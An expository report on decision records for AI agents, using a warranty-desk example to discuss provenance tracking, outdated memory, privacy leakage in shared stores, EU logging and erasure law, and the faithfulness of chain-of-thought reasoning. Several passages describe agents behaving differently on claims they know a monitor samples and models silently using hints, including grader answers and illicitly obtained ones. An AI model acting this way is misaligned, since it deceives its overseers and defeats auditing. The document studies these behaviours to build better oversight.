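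The Control record contains a hash of the authorized action, and the Execution record contains a hash of the action carried out. If the desk authorized 290 euros and the system paid 2,900, the hashes would differ. If there is no Execution record, the comparison returns "missing", because the system may still have paid. A Decision record names the policy behind the decision but need not contain the exact version. The desk would have to attach version 3 of its policy for someone to be able to apply the old rules again.

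AIREP is still experimental. All 54 checks in its main test run succeeded, but the project ran them on its own software. Joel Hillier of Certisyn wrote a separate program to check AIREP records, and its results matched the expected ones in 17 of 18 cases. The project attributes the mismatch to a mistake in the expected result. The test was not blind, because Hillier's test package included the expected results. As of September 2026, no outside developers had built both a program to write records and one to check them for the same version, and Abak had not measured how the format performs under heavy use.

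### Correcting an entry without erasing it

Suppose the desk discovers in July that phone note 5571 was about the customer's tumble dryer. The desk then adds a new entry that supersedes decision 412 and states what it learned. A replay up to March still returns the exception, and a replay up to July returns the correction. Personal data may need different treatment if the customer has a right to have it erased.

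The correction doesn't automatically update everything that relied on the old entry. The June decision on the dishwasher may cite entry 412, and an agent may have summarised both cases as "phone notice is enough". That summary may not mention the note, so a search for "5571" could miss it.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, deal with this by storing a link from each item to whatever it came from. When somebody withdraws a source, the software follows these links and flags the items that depend on it. It keeps them for auditors but limits how agents can use them. Each item has a trust value *ρ* between 0 and 1, which takes account of its sources, its writer and how often agents have summarised it. In a search, the software multiplies this value by *s*, a measure of how close the item is in meaning to the question:

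$$\mathrm{Score} = s \times \rho$$

If any source in an item's history has been withdrawn, the software multiplies the item's trust value by 0.15, so 0.8 would fall to 0.12. Before an agent acts, the software checks the supporting items again. An answer needs at least one item with a trust value of 0.30, most other actions need 0.60, and high-risk ones need 0.85. The software also blocks any high-risk action that relies on a flagged item. Permissions are separate from trust. The software removes items that an agent may not read before it ranks the rest, since a very relevant private item could otherwise outrank a permitted one.

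Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 artificial tasks in office work, software engineering and research assistance, using the model Qwen2.5-7B. In 450 of the tasks, someone withdrew, partway through the task, permission to use a source.

| System | Task success | Exactly the right decision | Went ahead after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning in one shared memory | 67.3% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
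| Labels on each item, but no tracing of earlier sources | 74.7% | 46.4% | 39.3% |
| MAP-Graph | 95.0% | 72.7% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the trust values | 87.4% | 56.4% | 0% |
| MAP-Graph without the check before acting | 69.4% | 42.6% | 35.1% |

The system with labels had the same information about each item as MAP-Graph but did not check what the item came from, so MAP-Graph's advantage comes largely from following the links and acting on what they show. Task success counts any cautious response as correct when the right decision was not to go ahead, so the figures for exactly the right decision are more informative. A team that looked only at task success would also have preferred a less safe version of the system. When Wang and colleagues removed the permission filter, task success rose to 96.0 percent, but every observed attempt to read a forbidden item succeeded.

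The tasks came from templates, the actions were simulated and each system had only one run. The benchmark also identified withdrawn and untrustworthy sources for the software. MAP-Graph does not detect on its own when a new text contradicts an old one, and it has no general way to supersede entries. It emptied its memory between tasks, so the test does not cover a gap as long as the one from March to June. In a smaller test with another model, GLM-4-9B, the system with labels had slightly higher task success than MAP-Graph (88.9 against 86.3 percent), but MAP-Graph made more exact decisions.

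### Entries that become outdated without a correction

A later event can make an entry useless even if no later entry refers to it. Suppose an agent books a technician to visit a customer's home in Lyon, then pauses its work on the claim. The customer moves to Lille, and another agent records the new address. The record of the appointment is still accurate and no entry cancels it, but the first agent should not send the technician to Lyon when it resumes work.

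*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit invalidation. Its system saves what an agent knew when it left and compares this with everything that happened in its absence. It first removes items that a later entry explicitly replaced. It then searches broadly for events that might undermine the remaining items, and separately checks whether each event does. An item must also come from a recorded source, apply to the current task and be something the agent is allowed to see. The system assembles a short briefing from the remaining items to cover the agent's unfinished duties. If the items cannot cover those duties, the agent has to start afresh or wait.

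Xiong and colleagues tested this on cases in which one agent left, four others changed the shared state and the first one returned. They compared it with giving the agent all its old memory back, giving it an empty memory and three other methods. The results with the model Qwen3.5-122B were:

| Test | What made old items invalid | Correct with TRACE | Correct with the best of the other five methods |
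|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | Explicit replacements | 65.2% | 72.4% (empty memory) |
| STALE Type II | Events that did not mention them | 52.3% | 30.0% (a system that checks memory updates) |
| ManBench-Return | Errors that spread between agents | 94.3% | 96.4% (empty memory) |

The extra work therefore seems worthwhile mainly when nobody has marked the old items as outdated. TRACE also had the best results of the six methods on STALE Type II when tested with models from Google and DeepSeek. When Xiong and colleagues removed the step that looks for implicit invalidation, the Qwen result fell by 25.8 percentage points.

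In ManBench-Return, a more accurate memory did not lead to more correct answers. TRACE kept 96.0 percent of the available valid information and rejected 98.8 percent of the invalid information, but agents with an empty memory, which keeps nothing, gave slightly more correct answers.

On a smaller set of STALE cases, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per case, 2.3 times as many as the lower-token methods. CUPMem, a system that updates its memory as new information arrives, was more accurate on this set (80.6 percent against TRACE's 58.9 percent) but used four times as many tokens. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3 percent in the group with the shortest absences to 43.3 percent in the group with the longest. TRACE also needs a saved record of the information the agent had when it left, which many logs may not contain.

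### Finding the entry again

In June, the deciding agent has to find decision 412 among thousands of entries. A keyword search works well for "phone note 5571", but a search for "phone call" misses an entry that says the customer rang. Search by meaning can find that entry, because the software turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Once the agent has found one relevant entry, it can follow source links to the evidence, or backwards from the evidence to other decisions that used it.

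Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, combines keywords and meaning in a system that keeps an agent running for weeks. Meaning counts for 40 percent of an entry's score and keywords for 25 percent. The rest depends on matching fields and subject area, how recent the entry is and how well it has served before. For the last of these, the system uses this formula:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{retrievals} + 2}$$

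An entry that an agent used ten times, all successfully, scores 11/12, or about 0.92. If all ten uses had failed, it would score 1/12, or about 0.08.

Brady tested retrieval on 800 artificial cases with 200 queries. The system returned four cases for each query, and the score was the share of those that were relevant. The combined search scored 0.956, compared with 0.920 for search by meaning alone and 0.921 for keyword search alone. The gain was larger on the hardest queries, where the combined search scored 0.883 and search by meaning scored 0.796.

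The test counted a case as relevant if it was from the same subject area as the query and shared at least two keywords with it. As Brady notes, this favours any method that uses keywords. The reported 95 percent confidence intervals for the combined search (0.936 to 0.974) and search by meaning (0.895 to 0.943) overlap slightly, although the paper states that they do not. All the cases had the same history of use, so the test could not show whether the utility formula helps.

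Springdrift also lowers its confidence in stored facts as they get older:

$$c_t = c_0 \cdot 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *c*₀ is the original confidence, *t* is the age in days and *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, a confidence of 0.8 falls to 0.4 after 30 days and 0.2 after 60. The software calculates the reduced confidence when an agent reads the fact. It doesn't overwrite the stored value, so an auditor can still see the original 0.8.

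Gradual fading makes sense for a fact such as a technician's availability, which becomes less reliable with time. It makes less sense for a washing machine's purchase date, which doesn't change, or a supervisor's spending limit, which should apply in full until somebody changes it. For such entries, an explicit end date or a superseding entry seems better. When two facts conflict, Springdrift keeps the one with the higher confidence in its working index, so an incorrect fact can override a correction that was recorded with lower confidence.

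### Springdrift as a complete system

Springdrift divides its records among ten append-only stores. If it ran the warranty desk, they might contain the following:

| Store | Example from the warranty desk |
|---|---|
| Narrative | An account of how the agent handled the washing-machine claim |
| Threads | A group of entries about late claims |
| Facts | Phone note 5571 has no serial number |
| Cases | Late claim after an earlier call; paid as an exception; technician confirmed the fault |
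| Artifacts | The scanned receipt |
| Tasks | Get the technician's report |
| Endeavours | Clear the backlog of late claims |
| Communications | The email to the supervisor |
| Affect | A reading of the agent's emotion-like states, such as desperation |
| Cycle records | The model, tokens, time and tool calls of one run |

None of these is a complete decision record, so a reader would have to assemble decision 412 from several stores, using the identifier of the run that created each entry. A language model writes the agent's account of what it did after the work is finished. It first writes a plain reflection on what worked and what failed, then turns this into a narrative entry and a case. A separate log records the tool calls and model calls as they happen, so a reader can compare the account with the log.

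The software saves a copy of all these files every five minutes in Git, a system that programmers use to track changes. Git links each saved version to the previous one by a hash, which gives some protection against hidden edits, especially if the operator also sends copies to another machine. When Springdrift restarts, it loads only the last 30 days into its index by default. After a restart in June, the files would still contain the March exception, but the agent's ordinary search would miss it unless the operator had changed this setting.

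Brady ran one instance with one operator for 23 days in March 2026, and it was active on 19 of them. It produced 494 narrative entries and 24,035 log entries, which took up 41.3 megabytes. To demonstrate an audit, Brady reconstructed a run from 28 March using only the files. The run lasted 56 seconds, and the log lists its six model calls and five tool calls in order. Brady describes this run as the one in which the agent diagnosed a fault in its own logging, but the same paper dates that diagnosis to 15 March.

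On 29 March, the agent also replied to an email by referring to a web interface conversation from that morning, without being told to connect the two. This and the diagnosis are among five episodes that Brady selected to show what the design makes possible. Brady did not run the agent without its stores or compare it with another system, and acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. The deployment shows that such a system can work for a few weeks, but it does not measure how much the records helped.

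In another of the five episodes, a subordinate agent had a tool for asking the operator questions, which put its text into the main agent's input as if the operator had typed it. The log therefore attributed the messages to the wrong source. The main agent noticed on 21 March that the conversation looked odd and worked out the cause. According to Brady, the fault was real, and subordinate agents now return their results to the main agent in a separate, structured form.

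## Who may read the record, and how long must it be kept?

The accountant who checks decision 412 wants the company to keep and link everything about the case, but the customer may not. Suppose she told the intake agent that the repair was urgent because she does the washing for her sick father, and the agent copied this into message 88. The shared store now holds a health detail about a man who never dealt with the company. Three agents and a supervisor can read it, and nobody can delete it.

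In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind proposal for markets in which AI agents trade services, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) call for auditable provenance for agents' actions and decisions, including the main decision parameters. Overseers could then trace a harmful outcome through a chain of agents to the decision that started it. The logs could go into an append-only ledger protected by a hash chain.

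The same proposal limits who can read what. Each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, that determines which database tables it may query. Agents also get no information about how the monitoring works, because they could use it to avoid detection. At the warranty desk, a deciding agent that knew which claims the reviewing agent samples could take more care over those claims. Tomašev and colleagues designed this for a future network of agents and report no experiments.

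### Reading rights and separate stores

A company can attach a list of permitted readers to each entry and have the software check it before every search. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, give a rule for deciding who belongs on the list. They apply it to lessons that agents learn from their work, but it also suits decision records. For an entry *e*, let *G*(*e*) be the combinations of user and agent for which the entry is valid, and *D*(*e*) the combinations it can reach without exposing the user it came from. The permitted audience has to lie within both:

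$$\mathrm{Aud}(e) \subseteq \mathcal{G}(e) \cap \mathcal{D}(e)$$

The advice to check phone records before denying a late claim applies to every agent at the desk and reveals no one's private information. The remark about the father is relevant to one claim at most, so it should stay with that claim.

The MIXUA system has separate stores for one user with one agent, one user with any agent, and one agent with any user, plus one shared by everybody. It splits the history of each run into a protected part and a reusable part, and a separate writer turns each part into entries. Entries from the protected part can go only into their owner's stores, so the system doesn't rely on the writer to label private material correctly.

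In tests with five users and seven agents, MIXUA raised the share of tasks completed by up to 16 percentage points compared with no memory. At most 0.02 percent of the privacy checks found a planted private fact in a store where it did not belong. Users' document preferences, such as a date format, leaked into another user's memory more often, in 0.9 to 4.8 percent of checks depending on the version of MIXUA.

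Separate stores mean more work for an auditor. If she can read only the shared store, she may find the advice about phone records but not the case behind it. She needs access to all the stores, as outside investigators do after an incident, and this makes her account worth stealing. The company should therefore log what she reads. It also has to keep the lists of readers up to date, because a list written in March won't include an accountant who arrives in May.

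### What leaks from a shared memory

Some designs let the agents decide what to share. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works, using a benchmark of 265 invented workplace scenarios in which several users share one system of agents. The tasks include assigning work and planning a patient's discharge from hospital. The benchmark is based on contextual integrity, the principle that information should move only in ways that fit the setting where someone first shared it. For example, the personnel department may need to know about an employee's medical appointment, but a colleague planning a meeting needs to know only that she is busy from ten to eleven.

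Each fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task requires it and another for which users may have it. An agent commits an appropriateness violation if it passes on a fact that should not be used in the task. A visibility violation occurs when a fact reaches a user who should not have it, for example through a memory that that user's agent can read. Every task can be solved correctly without either violation.

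Gupta and colleagues compared four memory conditions on 90 of the scenarios, running each scenario three times. Each user had an agent, and a coordinator passed messages between the agents. All the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with a strong instruction to protect privacy. In the no-memory condition, agents kept their message history in the prompt. In the private condition, each agent wrote notes that only it could read. In the shared condition, every agent could read and write to a single store. The hybrid condition provided both private and shared memory.

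| Memory | Messages per run | Required facts gathered | Inappropriate facts passed on | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 58.9% | 16.1% | 11.0% |
| Private | 12.3 | 54.3% | 13.7% | 10.1% |
| Shared | 5.7 | 66.4% | 12.4% | 34.8% |
| Hybrid | 6.1 | 65.5% | 11.8% | 36.5% |

With a shared memory, the agents gathered more of the facts they needed and sent fewer than half as many messages, but about three times as many hidden facts reached the wrong user. In the hybrid condition, each agent had a private place for sensitive facts, but many of those facts still ended up in the shared store. Results were similar without a coordinator, where visibility violations rose from 13.4 percent with no memory to 34.4 percent with shared memory.

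Stronger instructions helped only partly. In a smaller test with 36 scenarios, a hybrid memory and no coordinator, the strong privacy instruction reduced visibility violations from 50.0 to 35.6 percent, but it also reduced the share of required facts that the agents gathered, from 92.6 to 64.3 percent.

A single run usually leaks less than these figures suggest, because a fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of the three runs. The labels for who may see a fact are also debatable, since people who checked a sample agreed with them in 80.6 percent of cases. The software emptied the memory after each run, so the test does not show what builds up over months. Every agent could read the whole shared store, so the test did not cover reading rights for single entries either. The results still suggest that a company should enforce such rights in software and not rely on a prompt.

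MIXUA's much lower leakage figure is not directly comparable, because many of its planted facts, such as a half-completed loan application, had little to do with the agents' tasks. Agents in PiSAs also rarely leaked irrelevant personal details, passing on 1.6 percent of them when averaged over eight models and three system designs. They passed on 35.9 percent of private details attached to a fact the task needed, and 53.0 percent of facts that looked relevant but should not have influenced the decision. The father's illness is an attached detail, because it explains why the repair was urgent.

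### Redacted views

A redacted view shows only part of an entry, while the store keeps the original. The accountant could see the dates, the amount and the approval without the remark about the father. If the software hashes each field separately, she can check that the fields she sees belong to the original entry. But she can't tell whether the hidden text would change her conclusion. If the supervisor approved the payment out of sympathy for the family, the redacted view would hide the real reason. Someone therefore needs the authority to open the original in a dispute.

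Including a clean version of a sensitive fact in the entry from the start helps. Gupta and colleagues tested this with a single agent that assigned work and could see all the data. One scenario included the fact that an employee had an oncology appointment from ten to eleven. With the plain fact, the agent passed on 18.0 percent of the inappropriate information. A warning that the details were sensitive only reduced this to 16.5 percent. When the scenario also gave a clean version, which said only that the employee was unavailable at that time, the figure fell to 4.9 percent and the agent gathered just as many of the required facts. The practical difficulty is that somebody has to work out which part of a fact the task needs.

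Filters can try to do this automatically. PrivacyChecker, for example, identifies who is sending what information about whom, and removes or generalises whatever seems inappropriate. Gupta and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 Sol with and without this filter, again as a single agent. The filter reduced appropriateness violations from 24.8 to 6.2 percent, but it also reduced the share of required facts gathered from 97.0 to 77.9 percent. An auditor relying on the filtered text would miss more than a fifth of those facts. The benefit is also less certain than it looks, because the same model did about as well without a filter in a separate run on 36 scenarios, with 6.5 percent violations and 81.4 percent of the required facts.

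### Erasing an entry by destroying its key

Limiting who can read a record or redacting what they see leaves the original in place. If the customer has a right to have her data erased, the company has to make it unreadable for everybody, but deleting text from a hash chain would break the chain.

One way around this is for the software to encrypt the personal fields before writing an entry, using a separate key for each customer that is stored outside the log. It then computes the hash from the encrypted text. When the company has to erase a customer's data, it destroys that customer's key. The encrypted text doesn't change, so every hash still matches, but nobody can read the personal fields any more.

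Deleting the readable text and keeping only its hash would be less safe. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could quickly hash them all and find the match. The same attack works on other short fields, such as telephone numbers.

After the company destroys the key to decision 412, an auditor can still confirm that nobody changed the entry. If the desk left the policy version, the 310-euro limit and the approval unencrypted, she can check those too. She can no longer check whether the customer phoned in January, and the company can't prove it if the payment is disputed. When the desk writes an entry, it therefore has to decide which fields a later reader will need. But even a few unencrypted dates may let anyone with the sales records identify the customer.

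The method also fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, or if an agent has already copied the text into a summary or another entry. The links that MAP-Graph uses to find everything based on a withdrawn source would help the company find those summaries and entries. Whether destroying a key legally counts as erasure is a separate question, since the encrypted text still exists and someone may one day break the encryption.

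### Erasure and retention in European law

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when the company no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected them for. The right does not apply where the law requires the company to keep the data or where the company needs them for a legal claim. The appliance company could probably keep the amount and date of the March payment for its accounts, but a record of the father's illness would be much harder to justify.

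The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires logs to be kept, but only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. An agent that rejects job applicants is probably a high-risk system, but a warranty desk for washing machines probably isn't.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The 2024 text, as reproduced in *Article 12 Record-keeping*, requires them to be able to record events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation in use.

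Article 19 of the original Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the retention period. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly data-protection law, may set a different period. Article 26(6) gives deployers, the organisations that use the systems, a corresponding duty with the same minimum. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires.

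The same log can therefore be subject first to the six-month minimum and then to the right to erasure. Suppose a company uses a high-risk system to reject a job applicant on 1 March 2028. It normally has to keep the log until at least 1 September. If the applicant asks for erasure in October, the company needs another reason to keep the log, such as a discrimination claim she might still bring.

These duties start later than the Act originally provided. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as reasons for the change. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The guide gives the delay as 16 months for Annex III uses, which moves their start date from 2 August 2026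 to 2 December 2027, and 12 months for Annex I products, which moves theirs from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular requirements for products whose own safety laws already give equivalent protection.

### Events or reasons

Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) cover logs of events and don't explicitly require anyone to log reasons. The Act's most specific logging rules are for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, reproduces the minimum contents of these logs: the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A log could meet these requirements without recording why those people accepted the match.

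International guidance recommends considerably more. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore of researchers, AI companies and government bodies, and it has no legal force. Under its auditability principle, developers should log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces. These traces should show how the agent broke its goal into steps, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did for them.

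Deployers are responsible for adapting the logging to their own use, protecting the logs against tampering and setting up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their logs consistent, even across organisations. At the warranty desk, the developer of the agents would provide a field for rejected options, and the appliance company would decide who may read it.

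The guidance describes its findings as exploratory and says that logs can contain sensitive material that needs separate protection. Reasoning traces add to this problem because they include ideas the agent considered and dropped. Suppose the deciding agent briefly considered denying the washing-machine claim because the customer had made several claims before and might be dishonest. This suspicion wouldn't appear in the final decision, but it would stay in the trace. The customer would have good reason to want it erased, while an auditor looking for unfair treatment would want to read it.

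## Does the recorded reasoning show why a decision was made?

An auditor who reads in a trace that the deciding agent suspected a customer of dishonesty can't tell from the trace alone whether the suspicion affected the decision, because the agent may have written it down and then ignored it. Similarly, the rationale in decision 412 may not show why the agent proposed the payment. It states that the customer gave notice in time and only the written form was late, but message 88 also mentioned her sick father, and the agent may have acted out of something like sympathy.

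### Four texts under one label

A field labelled "reasoning" can hold any of four texts:

| Text | Example from the warranty desk | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, written before the decision | The agent goes through the dates, the phone note and clause 9, then proposes to pay | The model had this text in its context when it chose, so the text could have affected the choice |
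| Rationale, requested together with the decision | The record form asks for a decision and a reason in one reply | The grounds on which the agent defends the decision, which a reader can check against the policy |
| Summary, written afterwards | In the evening, the agent writes an account of the day's claims | How the agent describes the case later, possibly with information it did not have when it decided |
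| Reconstruction by another model | An auditor's model receives the claim and the payment and writes reasoning that connects them | One route by which a model could get from the claim to the payment |

A language model writes its reply from left to right, so a requested rationale that comes after the decision in the same reply cannot have influenced it. If the record format puts the rationale first, the rationale can influence the decision, though it may not.

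Asking for a reason also produces reasons the agent would not otherwise have given. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had three models choose between candidates with short profiles. The models explained a rejection by naming a missing fact in 20.8 percent of cases when unprompted and in 72.5 percent when asked directly, while their accuracy hardly changed. In about 32 percent of the specific complaints, the profile contained the fact the model called missing. An auditor can catch this error without an experiment by comparing the rationale with the context field.

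### Convincing and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg, who also hold that faithfulness comes in degrees. The paper adds that a check is useful only if the explanation could fail it. Some methods of explaining models gave the same output after researchers randomised the model's weights, so those methods cannot have been explaining the model.

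The standard test changes one thing in the input and asks the model again. In the notation of *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a model receives the input *X* and produces a decision *Y* and an explanation *Z*. The experimenter adds one factor, Δ, and obtains a new decision *Y*′ and a new explanation *Z*′. The explanation counts as faithful if

$$Y' \neq Y \iff \Delta \text{ is mentioned in } Z'$$

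The warranty desk could add the line "The customer has bought six other appliances" to a late claim that the agent had denied. If the agent now pays the claim and its rationale cites only the phone call, the rationale omits something that changed the decision.

Researchers disagree about how to treat cases where the decision stays the same. Under the formula, an agent that mentions the six appliances and still denies the claim has given an unfaithful explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses an older test, which inserts random adjectives before nouns, and treats an unchanged decision as uninformative. That seems more sensible for decision records, since a good rationale may mention a fact in order to dismiss it.

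The choice also affects the reported rate of unfaithful rationales. Suppose the desk adds the line to 100 claims, 20 decisions change, and 10 of those 20 rationales don't mention the line. The rate is 50 percent of the cases where the test could detect an unfaithful rationale, or 10 percent of all cases.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

The best-known application of this test is Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Chen and colleagues inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from the MMLU and GPQA benchmarks, then examined the cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones, so a long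 chain of thought is not evidence of faithfulness. Models that learned to exploit hints through training that rewarded only the outcome mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with openly available weights, some of them released as late as early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 runs, a hint in words moved the answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought in those runs relied on the hint openly. It did in 69.7 percent of them, but the rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The size of the model explained almost none of the variation. The type of hint mattered a good deal:

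| What the hint claimed | Influenced runs in which the chain of thought acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

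The first row is the most worrying for a shared store, because a precedent also gives the agent an earlier answer. If the June agent follows decision 412, it may not say so in its reasoning.

The higher overall rate does not show that newer models are more candid. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and obtained 74.8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model. Likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The judging method also has a large effect. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, put the average at 82.6 percent. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3 and 98.9 percent. Young ran each question only once per condition, so some answers may have changed for reasons other than the hint.

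Which text a decision record keeps may matter as much as which model wrote it. Young searched for keywords separately in the chain of thought and in the final answer. On average, about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they know. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a decision record that keeps only the final rationale loses many of the references to the hint.

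### When a model needs its reasoning

A chain of thought can omit some influences and still be useful to an overseer. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, distinguish the strict requirement that the text match the model's computation from the weaker one that it correlate with behaviour an overseer cares about. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) cites a 2025 post titled "CoT may be highly informative despite unfaithfulness" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

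The case for relying on recorded reasoning is strongest for difficult tasks. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without writing anything down. But if it has to combine 30 service visits, three partial refunds and a spending cap, it may be unable to reach the result without writing out intermediate steps. Those steps are then part of how the model reached the result, and an overseer can read them.

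Experiments that alter the reasoning give this some support. Lanham and colleagues, also cited by Young, cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, and found that the effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on judging the sentiment of a text and on school mathematics, removing one sentence of reasoning at a time. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, scored below 18 percent for necessity, so they could do without most of their sentences. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, depended on their sentences more. They scored above 0.2 on the study's summary measure, while general-purpose models scored at most 0.03.

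Both tasks are easy for current models, which may be why so much of the reasoning was unnecessary, but a sentence can also be unnecessary because another one repeats it. The results are therefore consistent with the argument about difficult tasks but don't test it directly. The desk's late claims are mostly simple, so the agent could probably decide many of them without the steps it writes down.

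Another measure of usefulness is whether the reasoning helps a reader predict the model's next decision. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses seven datasets, most of which ask for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient has diabetes. It pairs each case with a similar real one, such as a patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk. Three other models then predict what the first model will decide, and the test measures how much its chain of thought improves their accuracy. Stronger predictors gain less because they already guess well without it.

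The desk could give its reviewing agent the March reasoning and ask it to predict what the deciding agent will do with the dishwasher claim. If the reviewing agent predicts 70 of 100 such decisions correctly without the reasoning and 85 with it, the reasoning contains information about the deciding agent's behaviour, even if it omits some causes.

### Rerunning decision 412 without clause 9

The desk can test whether the agent's proposal depended on clause 9, which allows exceptions, by rebuilding the agent's context as it was just before the proposal on 16 March and rerunning the case with three versions of it. The first is unchanged, the second lacks clause 9, and the third lacks an unrelated clause of similar length. The third is a control, because removing any text may change a model's output.

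The desk must use the same release of the agent and hide everything written later, particularly decision 412 itself and the technician's report. It should also remove other documents that quote clause 9 and disconnect the payment system. With 20 runs of each version, the number of proposals to pay might look like this:

| Unchanged | Clause 9 removed | Unrelated clause removed | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
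| 18 | 3 | 17 | The proposal depends on clause 9, as the record states |
| 18 | 18 | 17 | The agent proposes payment with or without the clause |
| 18 | 8 | 9 | Removing any clause disturbs the agent, so the test shows nothing specific about clause 9 |
| 11 | 9 | 10 | The case is borderline, and the rationale defends one of two answers the agent gives about equally often |
| 11 | 19 | 12 | The clause makes the agent more cautious, which contradicts the record |

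The first result supports the recorded principle but doesn't test the rest of the rationale. To find out whether the phone call mattered, the desk would need a separate set of runs without the phone note.

The second result does not prove that the rationale was false. The agent may have had two sufficient reasons, so that removing one would not change the decision. Or it may have learned in training that companies make exceptions. If the agent still cites clause 9 in the new rationales, it is getting the rule from somewhere else or making it up. If it mentions the sick father, the desk can remove that remark and run the case again.

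Small differences take more runs to detect. If the agent proposed payment in 18 unchanged runs and 14 runs without the clause, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 24 percent of the time. Repeating the run doesn't help if the agent always picks the most probable next word, because every run will normally be the same. The desk would then have to vary something that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the order of the documents.

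Rastogi's main experiment shows why controls are necessary. When a model rejected a candidate because its profile lacked a fact, Rastogi added a sentence supplying the fact and asked again. As controls, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the same profile, and added both sentences to a profile the model had not mentioned. In the first group of three small open models, supplying the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57 (interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant when these models chose among six candidates instead of four, and three other models did not show it.

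The clearest result was that, with six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence attracted the model's choice more often in the rejected candidate's profile than in the other profile. Without controls, an experimenter could have mistaken this effect of placement for evidence that the stated reason mattered. Automatic scoring also needs checking. An early version of the software that read the models' replies returned the option the model had just rejected in 17.1 percent of the responses that could be checked.

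Even a well-controlled rerun measures only what this release of the agent tends to do with this input. It cannot show what happened inside the model on 16 March or why the supervisor agreed. Its results would also be unreliable if entries in the recorded transcript had been falsified.

### Reconstructing reasons that nobody wrote down

Some agents answer without a chain of thought. Asking them to explain themselves changes their input and may change the decision. *Watson* (Rombaut, Masoumzadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves the agent's input unchanged and uses a second agent, with the same model and settings, to reconstruct the reasoning afterwards. The second agent receives the original input and output and fills in the text between them. If the model cannot do this, the second agent reasons from the input alone, and the software discards every attempt that ends in a different answer.

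Watson then checks these reconstructions against the original agent's behaviour. It hides one part of the prompt at a time and measures how much the output's word probabilities shift. A large shift means the hidden part was influential. A judging model rejects any reconstruction that neglects the influential parts or dwells on the others. Once at least ten reconstructions have passed, another model summarises what they have in common. If hiding the phone note hardly affected the warranty agent's output, Watson should reject a reconstruction built around the phone call.

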